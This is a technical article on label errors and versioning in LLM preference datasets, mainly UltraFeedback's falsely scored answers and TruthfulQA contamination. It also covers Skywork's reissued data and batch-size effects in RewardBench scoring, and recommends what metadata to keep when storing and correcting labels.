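In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 judged the 255,864 answers in two ways. It was given all four answers to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also critiqued each answer separately and gave it an overall score.

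DPO needs pairs of answers, so the H4 team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, prepared a "binarized" copy of the dataset and trained its chatbot Zephyr-7B-beta on it. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the team used the answer with the highest overall score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

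### Low scores that became tens

Argilla, which makes software for browsing and labelling data, found the fault in November 2023, after the H4 team had trained Zephyr. Argilla reports that its staff sorted the data by score, began reading, and found hundreds of answers with the highest possible overall score, 10, next to a highly negative critique. The developer dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, traced this to the worst answers, which could end up with a 10 after earning a score of 1 or less.

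Argilla could confirm the fault without judging the answers again because Cui and colleagues had published GPT-4's critiques along with its scores.

To find the remaining cases, the developers ran a sentiment classifier over the critique of the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Critiques generally became more positive as scores rose, but the correlation was −0.60 among the 9,964 answers at the top of the scale. About 1,800 answers had a score of 10 but a negative critique. That count is rough, since the classifier labeled one complaint about an empty answer as positive with 99% confidence. Argilla put the total at about 2,000.

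If each affected prompt had one false 10, the fault affected only 0.8% of the answers. But picking the highest-scored of four answers as the preferred one would nearly always select the false 10, so about 3.1% of the pairs would be affected. Almost all of those pairs would be in the wrong order, because the preferred answer should have received the lowest score.

If each reversed pair cancels one correct pair, the developer loses about 6% of the data, which is tolerable. The actual damage could be worse, because the reversed pairs have something in common. Among the critiques the developers discussed, one faulted a model for writing nothing and another faulted a model for offering to help with something else. The reversed pairs would also have an outsized effect in DPO, because a competent policy would disagree with most of their labels.

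### Leaked benchmark questions

Aside from its wrong labels, UltraFeedback has a contamination problem because Cui and colleagues included all the questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Training a policy on UltraFeedback therefore also trains it on the test questions.

In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a thread on a public leaderboard's discussion board, natolambert warned that the contamination had probably inflated the scores of Zephyr and other models. A moderator asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo asked the developers of another model trained on H4's copy of the dataset about the same problem, and named the copies from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and Argilla as clean.

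Removing test questions from a dataset and repairing its scores are separate fixes, so a reader who sees "cleaned" in the dataset's name needs to know which one its makers did.

### Which copies have the fault

Argilla avoided the false tens in its own copy by ignoring the overall score and averaging the four ratings. It also reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers and began working on a repair of the original. dvsrepo proposed dividing the false tens by 10. According to dvilasuero, the H4 team responded quickly and ran an experiment to check the new way of choosing pairs.

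These records are enough to answer the question for Argilla's copy and for the version of H4's copy used to train Zephyr. For any other download of the original or of H4's copy, the answer depends on its date, because a dataset on Hugging Face keeps its name when its files change.

Recent papers seldom give enough detail to resolve this. *PLC-DPO* (2026), on training with unreliable labels, uses H4's copy with the labels as provided. Sahoo and colleagues do the same, and trained both their policies and their three reward models on it. Any labelling error in that copy was therefore in the training data for both, and the reward models were likely to share it because they learned from resampled versions of the same pairs. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) starts from the original 63,967 prompts, and *RE-PO* (2025) starts from a derivative called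 mistral-instruct-ultrafeedback. All four papers give the dataset's name but not its version.

Row counts can show that two papers used different copies of a dataset. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* has 63,932 prompts, while a study discussed below used 60,908. But the count stays the same if someone changes only the labels.

The uncertainty matters most for research on label noise. *PLC-DPO* swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of pairs to see how well different methods cope. If a share $e$ of the labels was already wrong, swapping a share $\eta$ at random makes the true error rate

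$$e + \eta - 2e\eta$$

With $e$ at 10%, the "0%" condition has 10% wrong labels and the "30%" condition has 34%. The comparison between methods is still fair, but the actual noise levels are higher than stated.

### Effects on trained models

dvilasuero reports that Notus, a chatbot that Argilla trained on its own copy, beat Zephyr-7B-beta on AlpacaEval. This doesn't measure the harm from the false tens. Switching to averaged ratings changed the preferred answer for about half the prompts, or roughly 32,000, and the fault accounts for at most 2,000 of those. Whether repaired overall scores would do better than averages was still an open question for Argilla.

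Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on averaged ratings and another on overall scores, mixing in the same public datasets both times. The model trained on averaged ratings predicted human choices with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for the one trained on overall scores. Three quarters of the gap came from a single benchmark. They suggest that averaged ratings did better because GPT-4 applied a steadier standard when it saw all four answers at once. False tens could also explain the gap, if the overall scores in that experiment still had them.

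The best evidence on policies comes from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, who trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs chosen in each way:

| Measure | Before DPO | Overall scores | Averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
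| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

Training on overall scores still produced a gain of 3.5 points, compared with 4.2 for averaged ratings. If this copy of the dataset contained the false tens, the 0.7-point gap reflects both that fault and the different rating method, but if it didn't, the fault explains none of the gap. Either way, a policy can apparently learn a good deal from the overall scores. A clean test would train three policies on faulty overall scores, repaired overall scores and averaged ratings respectively, with everything else the same.

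The 11-point rise in truthfulness looks suspicious because UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, the benchmark Ivison and colleagues used to measure truthfulness. Training only on those prompts didn't improve truthfulness, but the subset is small, so this is weak evidence. Their results with pairs from the StackExchange forums are also inconclusive. Truthfulness reached 67.4 with 500,000 pairs, so a large rise is possible without UltraFeedback, but it was only 56.2 with 60,908 pairs.

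### Whose preferences the label records

A label can also match the annotator's intent and still be wrong for the developer who reuses it. *Helpful or Safe*, a 2026 study, rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. One general-purpose reward model, which was not trained on UltraFeedback, agreed with the stored label 73.0% of the time, and another, ArmoRM, agreed 74.6% of the time. But the part of ArmoRM that rates only safety agreed 45.2% of the time, which is below chance (p = 0.033). The study concludes that the single preferred-or-rejected label reflects one balance between helpfulness and safety.

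That conclusion is plausible, since Cui and colleagues never asked GPT-4 to rate safety, but the 45.2% is weaker support than it looks. It's only 24 pairs short of an even split, and many UltraFeedback prompts are for tasks like translation, where neither answer is dangerous. A safety score is close to arbitrary on such pairs and will agree with any label about half the time. Testing only pairs in which one answer is clearly unsafe would be more informative.

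Training on UltraFeedback also did no visible harm to safety in Ivison and colleagues' experiment. But DPO on two sets of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between chatbots, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with one set and 58.1 with the other. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

The labels in these cases are not outdated, and the volunteers' votes may accurately record what they liked. But a developer who wants something else needs different labels, or at least the separate ratings, which can be reweighted.

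### Label noise in other public datasets

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model called FsfairX to score five public preference datasets. In four of them (UltraFeedback, TuluDPO, ORPO and HelpSteer), the preferred answer got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the fifth, a dataset of code, where missing features and syntax errors make the worse answer easier to spot.

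It would be a mistake to read this as 20–30% wrong labels. If the reward model is right with probability $a$, a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, then

$$\text{agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If a reward model agrees with 75% of a dataset's labels, the labels could all be correct and the model right 75% of the time, or the model could be right 90% of the time and 19% of the labels wrong.

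FsfairX may also share errors with the datasets it was used to check. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a training mixture from the team that made FsfairX that includes UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. If FsfairX was trained on that mixture, it probably learned some of the errors it was supposed to find. This may not matter much for UltraFeedback, since the reward model in *Helpful or Safe* that was not trained on the dataset agreed with its labels about as often as FsfairX did.

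*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of label noise in common datasets that range from slight to nearly 50%. At the upper end, the labels would be little better than coin flips. The paper also notes that noise concentrates in complex or ambiguous prompts. Such estimates inevitably include some honest disagreement counted as error.

*RE-PO* gives an example of a preference label that is probably wrong. Both answers in the pair start with the correct category for a text. The rejected answer then adds a short explanation and stops, while the preferred one invents a long series of further problems and gets many of them wrong. The paper's method, which estimates how far to trust each label during training, gave this label a 0.037 probability of being right.

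Some labels don't come from a judgment of the answers. According to Argilla's *Clean an existing preference dataset*, the makers of orca_dpo_pairs assumed that the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was always better. Argilla scored the answers again. Geng and colleagues had good results with a similar rule, but a developer should know that the label is a guess based on which model wrote the answer.

To test whether filtering helps, Djuhera and colleagues combined the five datasets into UltraMix, keeping only pairs that had well-written prompts and whose preferred response also got the higher score from FsfairX. The final version has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the originals. Each of eight models averaged 1.1 to 2.5 points higher across 14 benchmarks when trained on UltraMix than when trained on TuluDPO.

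Better labels are only one possible reason for UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO. UltraMix also has a different balance of tasks, and Djuhera and colleagues changed its recipe after seeing the first version's benchmark results. With a Llama policy, the first version led TuluDPO by 0.20 points, but only because of TruthfulQA; it trailed by 0.14 points on the other 13 benchmarks. The final version still leads by 1.7 points without TruthfulQA, so its advantage depends less on that benchmark. How much leaked questions contributed depends on which copy of UltraFeedback went into the mixture.

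These datasets also overlap. TuluDPO, for example, contains much of UltraFeedback, so a developer who tests a result on both is partly using the same labels twice.

### Skywork's reissued data

Skywork AI handled a problem of this kind more openly than most. Liu and colleagues had built a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, and their reward models led RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the right answer. The benchmark's maintainers then warned them that about 5,000 of the dataset's prompts seemed to overlap with the test. The maintainers suspected that the Llama model that generated those prompts had been trained on the test prompts.

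Liu and colleagues ran the maintainers' matching script, which looks for shared sequences of seven or more words, on their own data and on two other popular collections:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

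In version 0.2 of the dataset, the subset responsible for most of the overlap with the test set no longer contains the matching prompts. Both reward models scored higher after retraining on this version with the same hyperparameters. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model from 93.8 to 94.3. Their scores should have fallen if they had gained from seeing test prompts.

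Liu and colleagues suspect that the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's. This is possible, since two pairs can share a prompt but have different answers or labels. But they also used a small validation set to decide when to stop the new runs, and with one run per model, gains of about half a point could have other causes.

Both versions of the dataset are numbered, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces the successor reward models, refers to the older models it compares against as "v0.2". Readers can therefore tell which version of the labels was used for each result.

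### One reward model, three results

A version number for the data isn't enough if a program computed the labels, because the same reward model can give the same text different scores. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the developers of the RewardBench software discuss a bug report from a user. The user had measured how often a reward model called beaver-7b-v1.0-cost agreed with the labels in AllenAI's cleaned copy of UltraFeedback. The result was 0.429 when the software processed one text at a time, 0.476 with two and 0.480 with three. (These figures measure agreement with UltraFeedback, not performance on the RewardBench benchmark.)

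The number of texts processed together is the batch size, and it ought to make no difference. It can matter for several reasons:

- **Padding and truncation.** Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the software adds filler tokens to the short ones and may cut off the long ones. The reward model gives its score at a token that marks the end of the text. If the software cuts off that token or looks in the wrong place, it reads the wrong number.
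- **Rounding.** Chips store numbers with limited precision, and small rounding differences between set-ups can reverse a pair whose two scores are close. Higher precision reduces the problem without removing it.
- **Faulty model code.** When the developers put five copies of the same text through a reward model based on DeBERTa, its scores ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one copy would beat another identical copy 68% of the time.

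The developers turned off truncation and moved the padding to the start of each text. They also corrected the chat template, the markers that show the model where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. Agreement on the 985 test pairs was then:

| Batch size | Original software | New padding, no truncation | Same, with correct template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.431 | 0.466 | 0.452 |
| 2 | – | 0.478 | – |
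| 3 | – | 0.479 | 0.460 |
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.456 |
| 20 | – | 0.465 | 0.461 |

Most of the discrepancy therefore came from how the software prepared the text. The gap between batch sizes 1 and 5 shrank from 4.6 points to 0.1, though other batch sizes still differed by up to 1.4 points. The developers consider an error of 1–3% unavoidable on most such results.

They also suggest that better reward models, which separate good answers from bad ones by a wider margin, should be less sensitive to this noise, but their own figures barely support this. The result for a strong reward model changed by 11 pairs out of 985 between batch sizes, and the result for a much weaker one changed by 10.

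All the results for beaver-7b-v1.0-cost are below 50%, possibly in part because it is a cost model, as its name suggests. A cost model is meant to give higher scores to more harmful answers, so software that treats higher scores as better ranks the answers in the wrong order. Stored scores need a note on whether higher or lower is better.

When a developer adds new labels to a stored file, the new answers may seem better or worse than the old ones only because the software has changed how it handles padding. Rescoring a few hundred of the old answers with the current set-up before adding the new labels would reveal this.

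### What a version history records

Hugging Face keeps a history of every dataset and model. Each change, or commit, has an identifier, a link to the previous version and a list of the lines that changed. For example, the account by dvilasuero is commit 1806313 to the Notus documentation. It follows commit dfabe92, adds 11 lines and deletes 4. If a paper gives only its dataset's name, others will normally download the newest version, but a commit identifier lets them download exactly the files the paper used.

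The history doesn't show what a change means for earlier results. That commit is titled "Update README.md", even though the text is about thousands of wrong scores. People have to put such explanations in the dataset card, a free-text page that accompanies the data, and they can write as much or as little as they like.

More formal records can be less informative. A library catalogue's entry for the binarized pairs, *Ultrafeedback* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), credits the dataset to researchers who used it in a paper, and shows neither a version nor who or what produced the labels. Its permanent identifier makes it easy to cite, but a reader couldn't tell from the citation whether the pairs include responses wrongly scored 10.

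The most common omission from public preference datasets is information about individual pairs. Djuhera and colleagues found that some datasets describe their overall composition but have few detailed annotations for each pair, and that several contain only a preferred and a rejected answer, with no indication of how much better the preferred one is.

Liu and colleagues' work shows why the details are worth saving. One of their sources, the Magpie datasets, included ArmoRM scores and the name of the model that wrote each answer. They noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, and suspected that it was unreliable on the larger models' answers. So before choosing pairs, they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one larger model, which they could do without scoring anything again.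 Anyone who wants to rebuild the collection needs to know about this adjustment, because it is part of how they chose the data.

### The record a stored label needs

| What to save | Why a later user needs it |
|---|---|
| The prompt, every answer, the model that wrote each answer and its system prompt | To judge whether the answers resemble what the current policy writes |
| Raw ratings and any written reasons | To find errors, and to choose pairs by a new rule without new labels |
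| The annotator: an anonymous ID for a person, or the exact version and weights of a model | To score more answers in the same way, and to know which datasets share an annotator's errors |
| The template, and which end of the scale is good | To avoid reading scores in the wrong place or backwards |
| Batch size, numerical precision, padding, truncation and software version | To reproduce the scores |
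| The threshold or rule that turned scores into labels, with any random seed | To rebuild the same pairs |
| The guidelines or instructions for the annotator | To tell a mistake from a change in policy |
| The date of each label | To measure label drift or discount old labels |

For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues varied the system prompt to make the answers more diverse, so the model's name alone doesn't explain how an answer was produced. The H4 team's rule for turning the ratings into pairs picks the rejected answer at random, so nobody can rebuild the same pairs without the random seed or the finished file.

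The source models include GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Alpaca, which are all far behind current models, so the answers are outdated even where the labels are correct.

### When the annotator is no longer available

Many stored labels come from a commercial model that its provider can withdraw. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of how language models grade essays, one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before the researchers could check whether it had memorised the essays. They kept its grades and a comparison between it and Sonnet 4.5, but had to warn readers that these results lacked a check that the other 11 judges had passed.

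Once a provider withdraws the model that labeled a dataset, nobody can use that model to label new answers, recheck doubtful scores or test for biases that researchers discover later. A reward model with public weights avoids this problem as long as somebody keeps the weights and the software to run them.

If the annotator is a commercial model that is being replaced, the developer can have the old and new annotators label the same sample while both are available. With 1,000 pairs, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The sample should include answers from recent policies, because two annotators that agree on old answers may still differ on new ones.

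### Correcting labels without losing old comparisons

A developer who finds an error has to choose between training on labels known to be wrong and losing the comparison with every earlier run. A few habits make the choice easier:

1. Leave the old files in place and publish the correction under a new version number.
2. Make one kind of change per version. Argilla's copy avoided the false tens and changed the rating method at once, which is why Notus can't show what the tens did.
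3. List every label that changed, with its old value, its new value and the reason.
4. Retrain at least one earlier run on the corrected labels, with its old settings.

The last step is to retrain an old model on the new version of the dataset, so that old and new results can be compared. When Liu and colleagues retrained their smaller reward model on version 0.2, its score rose by 0.6 points. Suppose they had also tried a new learning rate on version 0.2 and reached 94.0, which is 1.5 points above the version 0.1 score. Without the retrained model, they might have attributed the whole rise to the new learning rate, which added only 0.9 points.

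If new answers are labelled by a different annotator, the old answers need relabelling too. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* compares UltraFeedback's stored answers, which GPT-4 had labelled, with new ones from the current policy. The researchers used PairRM, a small ranking model, to label the new answers and relabel the stored ones, so that a difference between the two sets couldn't come from the change of annotator. However, this means their results on stored answers can't be compared directly with those of papers that used GPT-4's labels.

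If test questions have leaked into the dataset, the developer can leave the affected benchmark out of the comparison and keep the old models. Wrong labels take more work to deal with because they may have changed which run won a sweep. Rerunning 30 settings to correct 3% of the labels may not be worth the compute. A reasonable compromise is to retrain the winner and the two or three runs closest to it on the corrected labels, and to repeat the whole sweep only if their order changes more than it does between random seeds.
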